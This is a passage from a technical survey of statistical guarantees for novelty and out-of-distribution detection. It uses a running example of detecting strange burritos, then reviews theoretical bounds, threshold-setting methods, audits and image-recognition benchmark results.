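The assumption also rules out sources of strange instances that closely imitate normal ones. Normal burritos fall inside A 95% of the time, so a source with the same distribution would need a C of at least 950. A designer who assumes C = 10 therefore assumes that strange instances are far more spread out than normal ones.

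μ can also be read as a mixture in which one draw in C comes from the strange source. A designer who suspects 20 different faults and can simulate each of them can therefore use an equal mixture of the 20 simulations as the reference, which gives C = 20 for every fault on the list. With μ(A) = 0.001, the detector accepts at most 2% of the burritos that any one of these faults produces. For a fault that isn't on the list, the designer would need some other reason to believe that C is small.

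A tiny μ(A) can be misleading when there are many measurements. Suppose a detector measures ten properties and accepts only burritos in the middle tenth of the range for each. If μ is uniform, μ(A) is one in ten billion. Suppose a fault then makes one property uniformly random and leaves the other nine in their middle tenths. These burritos occupy a billionth of the space, so C is a billion and the bound on β is 10%, which is also its actual value. μ(A) is tiny mainly because burritos drawn from μ are usually wrong in several ways at once, whereas this fault affects only one property.

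Normal examples contain no information about C, so the designer has to justify its value from knowledge of how strange instances arise. C may be small for a broken sensor that returns arbitrary readings, but it is not small for poisoned burritos from the same kitchen if the detector measures only weight and saltiness. Unlabelled data can replace this assumption. *Novelty detection* (Scott and Blanchard, 2009) uses a sample that may contain strange instances to build detectors that are optimal whatever the distribution of those instances.

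### When rejecting rare instances is the best policy

A designer may be unwilling to name a reference distribution but still want to reject rare instances. El-Yaniv and Nisenson ask when rejecting them is the best policy against an opponent who can choose Q from a set of allowed distributions.

Rejecting the rarest instances isn't always best. Suppose normal burritos come in three kinds, with probabilities P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85), and the detector may reject at most α = 0.1 of them. A deterministic detector can reject the first kind or the second, but not both, since together they make up 15% of normal burritos. If the opponent produces strange burritos with probabilities Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), rejecting the first kind catches 1% of them and rejecting the second catches 2%. Rejecting the second kind is better whenever the opponent must produce it more often than the first.

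The gap can be much larger. Suppose the most common of many kinds makes up 4% of normal burritos, and an intruder who knows this makes only that kind. A detector with α = 0.05 could catch every strange burrito by rejecting that kind, but would catch none if it rejected only the rarest kinds instead.

El-Yaniv and Nisenson give two conditions that together make low-density rejection the best deterministic policy. The main one is that the opponent must be free to shift from common kinds to rare ones. Take any two kinds, j and k, where j is rarer among normal burritos, and suppose the opponent may choose a Q under which they make k more often than j. They must then also be allowed to make k no more often than they make j under Q, with the reduction in k added to j and all other kinds unchanged.

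This is enough because, if a detector rejects k and accepts j, swapping the two makes its worst case no worse. The new detector rejects j and accepts k, so it rejects fewer normal burritos, because j is rarer. It can do worse only against a Q that produces k more often than j. But the old detector caught no more against the opponent's alternative to that Q than the new one catches against Q itself. Repeating the swap leads to a detector that rejects rarer kinds before more common ones.

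The second condition is that the opponent can swap the amounts of any two equally common kinds. Without this condition, the choice between equally rare kinds could matter. A similar theorem for continuous measurements compares regions by their volume, so the units matter there as well.

An opponent who can choose any distribution satisfies both conditions. Rejecting rare instances is then an optimal deterministic policy, but only because every deterministic policy has a worst-case β of 100%, so its optimality is not evidence that β is low.

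### An opponent who must differ from normal

To get a lower β, El-Yaniv and Nisenson require Q to differ from P by at least a fixed amount Λ. One common measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(Q‖P) = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The divergence D(P‖Q) is not symmetric, so the order of the normal distribution P and the opponent's distribution Q matters. In the kitchen example, normal burritos are 50% bean, 30% chicken, 16% pork and 4% pineapple. An opponent who makes only bean burritos never makes pineapple ones, so D(P‖Q) contains the term 0.04 × log₂(0.04/0), which is infinite. Requiring D(P‖Q) ≥ Λ therefore doesn't restrict the opponent, who can satisfy it for any Λ by leaving out a single kind. Even an opponent who must make some of every kind can raise this divergence as far as they like by making one kind extremely rare.

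D(Q‖P) instead averages over the burritos that the opponent actually makes. It is large only if many of them are of kinds that are rare among normal burritos. For an opponent who makes a single kind, it equals log₂(1/pᵢ):

| Only kind made | D(Q‖P) |
|---|---|
| Bean | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 1.74 |
| Pork | 2.64 |
| Pineapple | 4.64 |

If Λ = 3, the opponent has to make some pineapple burritos. At α = 5%, the deterministic detector again rejects only pineapple. The opponent's best reply is about 65% pineapple and 35% pork, which just satisfies the requirement and gives a β of 35%. El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove that, outside some trivial cases, an optimal opponent in this game never needs more than two kinds. This lets them find the designer's best randomized policy by linear programming. Here that policy also rejects one pork burrito in sixteen, which uses the remaining 1 percentage point of the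 false rejection allowance and lowers β to 33%.

The result is very sensitive to Λ. At Λ = 2.6 the opponent can make only pork burritos, and the deterministic detector accepts all of them. The best randomized policy rejects some pork and some pineapple, and β is about 78%. In El-Yaniv and Nisenson's simulations with 50 kinds, randomized policies also did better, though neither type of policy was effective when Λ was small.

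Sometimes even a fairly large Λ doesn't help. In one of their examples, 16 kinds each make up 5% of normal instances and a seventeenth makes up 20%. With Λ = 3 and α = 0.2, the best solution to their linear program is no better than rejecting one instance in five at random. As with C, the designer cannot estimate Λ from normal examples.

### Learning with samples from a reference distribution

Lee and colleagues combine a reference distribution with a family of possible concepts. Let D be the distribution of all the instances the detector will meet, normal and strange together. The learner has normal examples and samples from μ, but does not need to know the density of μ. D is *smooth* with respect to μ if, for known constants σ ≤ 1 and q ≥ 1,

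D(S) ≤ (1/σ)·μ(S)^(1/q) for every set S.

When q = 1, this is the assumption behind the transfer bound with C = 1/σ, applied to all instances rather than only the strange ones. A higher q allows D to be more concentrated. For example, if μ(S) = 0.0001 and σ = 1/2, the set S can contain at most 0.02% of all instances when q = 1 and at most 2% when q = 2.

The condition limits D only from above, so the reference distribution may include many instances that never occur in practice. Lee and colleagues give the example of a search for genes that cause a disease, where the reference might be all known genes even though only some are relevant.

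This is the assumption that makes every family with finite VC dimension d learnable, even half-planes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total error is at most ε if the number of normal examples and the number of reference samples are each about

(d + log(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q),

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. With q = 1, halving ε takes four times as many samples, and with q = 2 it takes sixteen times as many. These figures concern data, not computing time. Lee and colleagues also have a faster algorithm, which needs further assumptions, and its running time still typically grows exponentially with 1/ε.

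The obvious learning method, which treats the reference samples as strange and chooses the concept that makes the fewest errors on the data, can fail because some reference samples look normal. Suppose 90% of normal burritos weigh between 200 and 300 grams and 10% weigh between 300 and 400, while 20% of the reference samples fall in the heavier range. With equal numbers of normal and reference burritos, accepting the heavier range causes twice as many errors as rejecting it, so the method rejects every burrito above 300 grams, including 10% of the normal ones.

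*Pessimistic-ERM* (the letters stand for empirical risk minimization) avoids this by treating the two samples differently. It considers only concepts that include all the normal examples, or all but a small tolerance, and picks the one that includes the fewest reference samples. This is close to looking for a minimum volume set within the family. A single round can still go wrong, as an example adapted from Lee and colleagues shows:

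- The possible concepts are "at least some weight" and "at most some weight", and the reference weights are spread evenly from 100 to 500 grams.
- In one world, good burritos weigh at least 200 grams, and all burritos, good and bad, are spread evenly from 100 to 400 grams.
- In the other world, good burritos weigh at most 400 grams, and all burritos are spread evenly from 200 to 500 grams.

In both worlds the normal examples are spread evenly from 200 to 400 grams, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in. The concepts "at least 200 grams" and "at most 400 grams" each include three quarters of the reference samples. If the learner picks "at least 200 grams" in the second world, it accepts every bad burrito.

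Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the procedure. After the first round, the learner discards the reference samples that its chosen concept excludes, here those below 200 grams. In the second round, it looks for the concept that excludes the most remaining samples and finds "at most 400 grams". The learner then accepts only burritos that satisfy both concepts, those from 200 to 400 grams, and makes no errors in either world. This combined concept is outside the family, and the example shows that no learner restricted to the family could do as well.

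The general algorithm runs for T = 1/(σε)^q rounds, and its limit on accepted strange instances comes from a short argument:

1. Each round discards a new batch of reference samples. No batch is larger than the one before, since otherwise the earlier round would have picked the concept that discards more.
2. The batches don't overlap, so the last one contains at most 1/T of the reference samples.
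3. The true concept was available in the last round. It would have discarded no more than the concept the learner picked, so at most 1/T of the reference samples are strange and still accepted.
4. With enough samples, the same holds for μ itself, up to a constant factor. Smoothness then limits the share of D that is strange and accepted to about (1/σ)·(1/T)^(1/q), which equals ε.

The last step applies the transfer bound again, but only to the part of the accepted region that lies outside the true concept. Each round may falsely reject a few more normal instances, which is one reason the algorithm needs so many examples.

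### Converting total error into a false acceptance rate

Lee and colleagues limit the share of all instances that the detector gets wrong, which is not β. If a share π of all instances is strange, then

total error = (1 − π) × false rejection rate + π × β.

A total error of at most ε therefore guarantees only that β ≤ ε/π. For ε = 1%, the limit depends heavily on how common strange instances are:

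| Share of strange instances, π | Guaranteed limit on β |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 100% |

At π = 1%, a detector that accepts everything meets the 1% limit. Guaranteeing a β of at most 5% at this π requires lowering ε to 0.05%. With q = 1, that takes about 400 times as many samples as ε = 1% does.

The smoothness assumption becomes weaker in the same way. Strange instances are part of D, so πQ(S) ≤ D(S), and smoothness with q = 1 then gives Q(S) ≤ μ(S)/(σπ). The constant C for the strange source can be as high as 1/(σπ), which is 200 if σ = 1/2 and π = 1%. A rare strange source can therefore be very concentrated without making D any less smooth.

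In the family where at most one of a million recipes is bad, a detector can have a low total error and still miss every bad instance. This family becomes learnable if μ gives every recipe the same probability. With σ = 1/2 and q = 1, the bad recipe can then make up at most two in a million of all instances, so a detector that accepts every recipe has a total error of at most 0.0002% but a β of 100%.

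## Guarantees from samples that contain strange instances

A designer can sometimes collect data that contain strange instances instead of guessing where they lie. Suppose a kitchen has a large batch in which one burrito in ten comes from a strange source, but nobody knows which ones. This batch and a clean sample of normal burritos are enough to estimate the false acceptance rate β.

### Estimating β by subtraction

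Say the batch holds 1,000 burritos, 100 of them strange, and the detector accepts 875. On the clean sample it accepts 95% of normal burritos, so it should have accepted about 855 of the 900 normal ones in the batch. The other 20 or so accepted burritos must be among the 100 strange ones, so β is about 20%.

In general, let F_normal(t), F_strange(t) and F_mixture(t) be the shares of normal, strange and unlabelled instances with a strangeness score of at most t. F_strange(t) is then the detector's β at threshold t. If a share π of the unlabelled instances is strange,

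F_mixture = (1 − π)F_normal + πF_strange,

and therefore

F_strange = (F_mixture − (1 − π)F_normal) / π.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use this formula to set a threshold. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.) Their motivating case is a survey of freshwater insects, where a classifier knows certain species and scientists have a fair idea of what share of a new catch belongs to others. The algorithm assumes that the designer knows π:

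1. Train a strangeness score on the clean sample.
2. Score every instance in both samples. For each clean instance, use only the parts of the detector that did not train on it.
3. For every score u that occurs in either sample, find the share of each sample that scores at most u.
4. Put the two shares and π into the formula to estimate F_strange(u).
5. Set the threshold to the highest u at which this estimate is at most q, the target for β.

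Choosing the highest such u keeps false rejections as low as the target allows. Because the estimated share is a difference between two noisy numbers, it can drop below zero or fall as u rises, which is impossible for the true share. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing the estimate into a curve without these faults, but in one of their tests this raised false rejections from 2.7% to 19.2%.

Like the conformal limit on false rejections, the resulting limit on β holds for any score. A bad score only makes the detector reject more normal instances. With a random score, for example, the detector must reject 95% of normal instances to bring β down to 5%.

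### How many examples it takes

With n instances in each sample, Liu and colleagues prove that β is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − π)/π)².

The proof assumes that scores vary continuously and starts from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality, which limits how far a sample's score distribution can be from the true one at any threshold. If both samples' distributions are within e of the true ones at every threshold, the division by π in the formula turns an error of e in F_mixture into e/π, and an error of e in F_normal into (1 − π)e/π. Together, these errors can shift the estimate of β by up to (2 − π)e/π. At π = 10%, keeping this shift within 5 percentage points requires e to be at most about 0.26 percentage points.

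For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires these sample sizes:

| Share of strange instances, π | Examples needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7,900 |
| 20% | 71,000 |
| 10% | 315,000 |
| 1% | 35 million |

With q = 5%, these numbers guarantee a β of at most 10%.

Inspecting burritos requires far less data than the subtraction method. If a kitchen finds 29 strange burritos by inspection and sets the threshold just below their lowest score, β exceeds 10% only if all 29 miss the lowest-scoring tenth of strange burritos, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. Finding 29 strange burritos takes about 290 inspections at π = 10% and about 2,900 at π = 1%. The subtraction method is therefore mainly useful where nobody can recognize a strange instance by inspecting it, or where inspection is very expensive.

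The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), adds a limit on false rejections at the chosen threshold. This limit is the false rejection rate measured on the clean sample plus a small margin. Guaranteeing both limits at once requires about 366,000 examples per sample at π = 10%. The designer still can't choose both error rates, because the possible pairs depend on how well the scores separate normal from strange instances.

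The 2022 paper also calculates how to divide a fixed total number of examples between the two samples. An even split is nearly optimal when π is small. If the designer divides δ equally between the samples, the unlabelled sample should get about 52% of the examples at π = 10% and 82% at π = 90%.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

Liu and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial data with nine independent Gaussian measurements. In each strange instance, three or four of the nine had their means shifted by three standard deviations. The score came from an Isolation Forest, a detector that splits the data at random and treats instances that are easy to separate from the rest as strange. The target for β was 5%, and these are averages over 100 runs:

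| π | Examples per sample | β | False rejection rate | False rejection rate at the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 29.0% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.2% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 9.4% | 10.1% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

In the first row, the unlabelled sample contains about one strange instance, so a poor estimate is expected. The theorem's sample-size requirement is also quite conservative. With 10,000 examples and π = 10%, β stayed below about 8% in 95 of the 100 runs, but the theorem would have required about 860,000 examples to guarantee that result.

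The real data were six data sets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for machine learning, and two sets of images. In each, some classes were treated as normal and the others as strange. On the UCI data, the detector falsely rejected between 3.6% and 26.9% of normal instances, depending on the data set and π.

Images were harder. With three handwritten digits as the normal classes and π = 40%, β was 4.3%, but the detector rejected 33% of normal images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 normal classes and 800 strange ones, β was 5.2% and the detector rejected 67% of normal images. Both detectors would have seemed successful if judged by β alone.

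When Liu and colleagues repeated the UCI tests with different sample sizes for the 2022 paper, false rejection rates ranged from 0.06% to 85.05%. The Isolation Forest did very badly on the Covertype data set, even when the algorithm was given the true π.

### The data give no upper limit on π

The designer rarely knows π exactly. An overestimate is safe for β as long as strange instances tend to score higher than normal ones. More precisely, the detector must be *admissible*, meaning that at every threshold it accepts at least as large a share of normal instances as of unlabelled ones. But even a small overestimate can have serious drawbacks.

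Suppose π is really 10% and the designer uses 11%. One in eleven of the burritos that the formula counts as strange is then actually normal. Even with unlimited data and a detector that catches every strange burrito, getting the estimated β down to 5% requires rejecting at least 45% of normal burritos.

In the 2018 experiments on UCI data, overstating π by up to one percentage point raised false rejections by 1 to 33.6 points. The share of strange instances caught rose by only 1 to 5 points.

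An underestimate of π can break the guarantee, and the two samples cannot rule one out. In the batch where the detector accepted 875 of 1,000 burritos, β was 20% at π = 10%. But the data would fit equally well if 200 of the burritos were strange and half of those looked exactly like normal ones. The detector would then have accepted 760 of the 800 normal burritos and 115 of the 200 strange ones, so β would be 57.5%.

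Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2009), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection*, deal with this by defining π as the smallest share of strange instances that could explain the difference between the samples. A lower limit on it is easy to find, because for any detector

π ≥ 1 − (share of unlabelled instances accepted) / (share of normal instances accepted).

In the example this is 1 − 0.875/0.95, or 7.9%. Blanchard and colleagues search over many detectors and allow for sampling error to get a lower confidence limit that approaches the smallest possible π as the samples grow. If the limit is above zero, the designer can conclude that the batch contains some strange burritos.

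The algorithm needs an upper limit, though, and Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful one exists without further assumptions if normal instances vary continuously. This is because a strange source could copy the kitchen's burritos exactly, except that it never makes one extremely rare kind. Unless that kind turns up in the samples, the batch looks the same whether this source made none of the burritos or nearly all of them.

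An upper limit therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as an expert's knowledge or the inspection of a random part of the batch. If inspectors find 100 strange burritos among 1,000, they can be 95% confident that π is below about 11.7%. They could also use those 100 labelled strange burritos to set the threshold directly.

Another option is to estimate π and accept that the limit on β is no longer proven. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators in 2022 and ran five of them with their threshold algorithm on the UCI data. On the larger data sets, most came close to the true π and gave results similar to those obtained with the true value. The SPY estimator consistently overestimated π, which caused many false rejections.

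In *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead assume a particular form for the ratio between the densities of the classes. This assumption determines π even when normal and strange instances overlap, and it gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples if the assumed form is correct.

### Learning what to look for

A designer who does not know π can still use the unlabelled sample to improve the score. Blanchard and colleagues call this *semi-supervised novelty detection*. They train a classifier to separate the clean sample from the unlabelled one, treating every unlabelled instance as strange. This leads to the right detector even though most of the unlabelled instances may be normal.

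By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector at a given false rejection rate rejects the instances with the highest ratio q/p of strange to normal density. The ratio between the unlabelled and normal densities is

(1 − π) + π × q/p.

This ratio rises whenever q/p does, so both ratios rank instances in the same order. For any π above zero, the detector that best separates normal from unlabelled instances therefore also best separates normal from strange ones.

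For example, the ordinary weight detector misses almost all of the forger's burritos because their weights are so close to the normal mean. But in a batch with 10% forgeries, weights very close to 300 grams are about 2.9 times as common as in the clean sample. A classifier trained on enough data would learn from this excess to reject the burritos nearest the mean instead.

The method is less accurate when strange instances are rare. Suppose a learned detector and the best one both reject a share α of normal instances, but the learned one accepts one percentage point more of the unlabelled instances. The extra instances it accepts are all strange, so its β is 10 points above the best detector's at π = 10%, and 100 points above it at π = 1%.

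The guarantee is also relative, because it limits only how far β exceeds the lowest value that any detector in the chosen family could reach at the same α, and that value may be high. If the batch contains no strange instances, the classifier is trained to separate two samples from the same source, so it may reject anything. Blanchard and colleagues guard against this by mixing in a small number of artificial instances spread evenly over the possible measurements. The detector then learns to reject whatever is rare, unless the batch contains enough real strange instances to outweigh the artificial ones.

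AdaDetect, a method that Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*, combines this idea with conformal p-values:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the unlabelled instances to be tested.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from this mixture, and use its estimated probability that an instance belongs to the mixture as the strangeness score.
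4. Compute a conformal p-value for each test instance from the calibration scores, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Ordinary split conformal detection has to keep the calibration examples out of training. AdaDetect includes them, but without labels that distinguish them from the test instances, so their scores remain exchangeable with those of the normal test instances. AdaDetect therefore keeps the false discovery rate within its target for any number of examples, however poor the classifier is. It doesn't limit β, because a classifier that learns nothing leads to few discoveries, and the strange instances go undetected.

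All these methods assume that normal instances come from the same distribution in both samples. If large burritos were a tenth of orders when the clean sample was collected but are half of orders now, a classifier may learn that they are strange. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) studies this situation and notes that no method can be guaranteed to do better than chance without some assumption that links the normal instances in the two samples.

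A few unnoticed strange instances in the clean sample do less harm to the subtraction method. Bashari and colleagues found that such contamination usually makes conformal detectors reject too little. If strange instances tend to score higher than normal ones, contamination makes the subtraction method overestimate β, so the algorithm errs towards rejecting too much. With 1% contamination, the estimate in the original batch would be about 27% instead of 20%.

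### Training on known strange instances

Sometimes the designer has labeled strange instances, such as burritos from past complaints. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, work out how much n such examples help when the designer already knows the normal distribution and chooses from a family of detectors with VC dimension d. For most families, the gap between the learned detector's β and the best possible β shrinks as √(d/n) in the worst case, so halving the gap takes four times as many examples.

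Learning is faster if the detectors in the family are nested, as when they differ only in the threshold on a single score. The designer may then need no strange examples, because they can pick the detector that rejects the most while staying within α. The labelled examples matter when the designer must choose which kinds of strange instance to catch.

The strange instances can also make that choice worse. Suppose all the complaints were about heavy burritos. A detector trained on those complaints may learn to reject only heavy burritos. If a new fault then produces light ones, that detector will miss nearly all of them, while one that rejects both extremes would still catch many.

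Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, found the same effect in neural networks. At a fixed false rejection rate, adding labelled anomalies to the training data made some kinds of test anomaly easier to catch and others harder. They studied six detectors, two trained only on normal data and four trained on labelled anomalies as well, using images of clothing, satellite measurements and records of misused radio spectrum.

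They also give a formula for how many examples it takes to measure the change reliably, but it assumes an unbiased sample of the anomalies the detector will encounter. A designer whose labelled anomalies are unrepresentative therefore can't use them to measure the harm they have done.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) examines what such a classifier learns by training one on coloured digits, with only blue anomalies. It then generates altered versions of various anomalies that are meant to look normal to the classifier. The results made sense for a blue zero but not for a cyan five or a yellow eight, which suggests that the classifier had mostly learned to treat blue as strange. The paper recommends methods designed for anomaly detection, such as training against a broad collection of unrelated images, as less prone to this bias.

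### Auditing what the detector accepts

A kitchen can also check a detector after putting it to work, by inspecting a random sample of the burritos it has accepted. Suppose inspectors look at n of them and find nothing wrong. If a share r of all accepted burritos were bad, the probability of this would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean inspections, the kitchen can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted burritos are bad. If the inspectors find one bad burrito, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

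This *rule of three* needs no clean sample, no value for π and no assumption about the score. But it limits the share of accepted instances that are strange, whereas β is the share of strange instances that the detector accepts. If A is the share of all instances that the detector accepts, then

β = rA/π.

When strange instances are rare, r can be tiny even when β is high. If one burrito in 1,000 is poisoned, a detector that accepts everything has a β of 100% but still has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 300 burritos.

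Inspecting the rejected burritos as well can put an upper limit on β. Suppose a detector accepts 8,600 of 10,000 burritos, and inspectors find that 950 of the 1,400 rejected ones are strange. If 300 randomly chosen accepted burritos are all good, then with 95% confidence at most 86 of the accepted ones are strange. The detector has therefore missed at most 86 of 1,036 strange burritos, or 8.3% of those in the batch. If the inspectors had found only 10 strange burritos among the rejected ones, the same audit result would mean that β could be as high as 90%.

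The number of inspections needed grows as strange instances become rarer. If π = 1% and the detector accepts 95% of all burritos, showing that β is at most 5% takes about 5,700 clean inspections. The inspectors must also be able to recognise a bad burrito. If they judge by taste and appearance and the toxin affects neither, they will find nothing wrong however many burritos are poisoned.

### When the strange source changes

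Each of these limits on β applies only to strange instances from the same source as the sample. A threshold chosen by subtraction stays valid if the share of strange instances changes, but not if their distribution changes. For example, if the strange burritos in a batch all weigh 500 grams, a threshold set on that batch guarantees nothing about poisoned burritos of normal weight.

The transfer bound, with the old source as the reference distribution, gives some protection if the new source resembles the old one. If no set of burritos is more than four times as probable under the new source as under the old one, a β of 5% can rise to at most 20%. No such factor exists if the new source makes a kind of burrito that the old source never made.

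Audits have the same limit, although the kitchen can repeat them. A new audit can reveal a new source of bad burritos, but only after the detector has started accepting burritos from that source.

Liu and colleagues say that their guarantee is unsuitable for adversarial settings because it requires strange instances to come from a fixed, well-defined distribution. A poisoner who learns which burritos the detector accepts can make only those. A search for instances that the detector accepts can likewise produce a distribution that no earlier sample represents.

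## Acceptance rates measured at a fixed rejection rate

A kitchen with a few hundred known bad burritos can run them through its detector and count how many it accepts. Strange photographs are easier to collect than strange burritos, so many published counts come from image recognition. Researchers train a neural network to sort photographs into a fixed set of classes, choose a threshold that rejects 5% of normal photographs, and count how many photographs from outside those classes the detector accepts. Repeating the count with several test sets shows how much β depends on the source of the strange photographs.

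### What "FPR at 95% TPR" counts

The usual measure is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR@95. Most of this literature, including *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used collection of benchmarks, counts normal images as positive. The true positive rate is then the share of normal images that the detector accepts, so FPR@95 is β at a false rejection rate of 5%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also use this definition.

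*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, mixes the conventions. It calls strange images positive but sets the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of normal images correctly. Under that definition of positive, FPR@95 would be 5% for every detector, so the reported figure only makes sense as β.

An author who applied the opposite convention consistently would report the false rejection rate of a detector that catches 95% of strange instances, which can be very different from β. Suppose 90% of strange burritos score higher than every normal one, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as normal ones. At a false rejection rate of 5%, β is 9.5%. To catch 95% of the strange burritos, the detector would have to reject half of the normal ones.

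Many papers also report the *AUROC*, the probability that a random strange instance gets a higher strangeness score than a random normal one. A score that ranks at random has an AUROC of 50%. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that even an AUROC above 90% does not guarantee a low false positive rate at a strict threshold. In one test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a detector had an AUROC of 84.2% and a β of 65.0%.

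### From plants to close relatives

Many of these tests use ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the normal data. The table below gives results for a strangeness score from *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025). A network converts each photograph into a long list of numbers, its *features*. The score scales each list, treated as a vector, to the same length and measures its distance to the nearest class average, giving more weight to directions in which normal photographs vary little. One column gives Rozumnyi and colleagues' results for the network EVA02-L, and the other gives Müller and Hein's results for ConvNeXtV2-B.

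| Strange images | β with EVA02-L | β with ConvNeXtV2-B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | – | 1.3% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Assorted objects (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Objects checked by hand to be outside ImageNet's classes (NINCO) | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| Classes similar to ImageNet's (SSB-hard) | – | 46.9% |
| Mislabelled images from ImageNet itself (Fi-ImageNet-1k) | 65.0% | – |

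Within each column, the network, the score and the 5% false rejection rate stay the same, and only the strange images change from row to row. The last row uses 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly filed under one of the 1,000 classes. One shows a tayra labelled as a weasel, and another shows a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. More than half show a close relative of the class they were originally given.

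Textures are an exception because many of those photographs also contain an object from an ImageNet class, so a detector is right to accept them. The NINCO paper checked 400 of the texture photographs and kept 288. On these, β with EVA02-L was 9.7% instead of 21.2%. Across eleven popular test sets, similar cleaning lowered the average β of the best detector for each set from 22.6% to 12.2%.

A test can also be wrong because the detector was trained on the supposedly strange class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, worse than guessing. The strange class was memos, but the training examples also included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training examples and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

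Researchers often divide test sets into "near" and "far", and detectors usually do worse on the near ones. For ImageNet this is partly true by definition. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the division there depends on how hard the images are to detect, not strictly on how similar their meaning is.

Large differences also appear where similarity is easier to judge. With CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as the normal data, a detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an FPR@95 of 0.01% on handwritten digits and 60.10% on CIFAR-10, which has other classes of animals and vehicles. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studied collections that each cover one visual domain, such as tissue samples or satellite images. With features from DINOv2, a network trained on a broad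 range of images, the FPR@95 was 1.09% for images from other domains and 81.21% for unseen classes from the same domain. Networks trained on only one domain can have the opposite weakness. Their training does little to preserve features that all the training images share, so they may miss images from a completely different domain.

### Telling the detector what to look for

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested detectors that compare images with words. These accept an image if it resembles the names of the 1,000 normal classes closely enough, relative to a list of names of other things. The researchers changed only the list and averaged β over eight networks:

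| List of other things | β on plants | β on mislabelled ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary words far from every normal class | 1.2% | 74.6% |
| Near relatives of each normal class, suggested by GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the strange images | – | 13.8% |

The list that works well for plants does badly on the mislabelled images, and the list of near relatives does better on those but much worse on plants. The limited budget is again the reason, since every detector in the table rejects 5% of normal images and the lists only change which ones. The detector in the last row is not usable, because it requires knowing what the strange images show. Its result shows that the networks' features distinguish most of these images from normal ones, and that the other detectors lack information about the strange source.

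### Conformal detectors with the same limit and different detection rates

Experiments with conformal methods show a similar contrast outside image recognition. Bates and colleagues applied an Isolation Forest to seven data sets, and strange instances made up 10% of each test batch. They limited the false discovery rate to 20%, so the false rejection rate varied between data sets.

| Data set | Average false discovery rate | β |
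|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 1.9% |
| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 58.3% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 82.4% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 98.8% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | about 100% |

The false discovery rate stays at or below its target on every dataset except Digits, where the excess is negligible, but β varies across almost its whole possible range. The detector meets the target on ALOI by flagging almost nothing.

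Calibration-conditional p-values make the guarantee hold for most individual calibration sets. They only slightly reduce the share of strange instances caught when the score separates the two kinds of instance well. On Shuttle, that share fell from 98.1% to 98.0%, but on Digits it fell from 41.7% to 9.6%.

The 99% detection rate that Hennhöfer and colleagues got with the nonconform package also came from an Isolation Forest on Shuttle, the easiest of these seven data sets, so it is a poor guide to results on other data sets.

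### House numbers that looked more normal than the training images

A *generative model* estimates how probable each possible image is, and a novelty detector can reject images with a low estimated probability, or *likelihood*. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images. A detector that rejected the 5% of normal images with the lowest likelihoods would have accepted nearly all the house numbers.

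Later work explained part of this. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2020) studied normalizing flows, a common kind of generative model, and found that their design leads them to learn how neighbouring pixels relate more than what an image shows. A smooth picture of a house number can therefore score well. Zhang and colleagues attributed the failure to small errors in the estimated probabilities. They also proved that nearly every score fails on some strange source, so no repair can work for every source.

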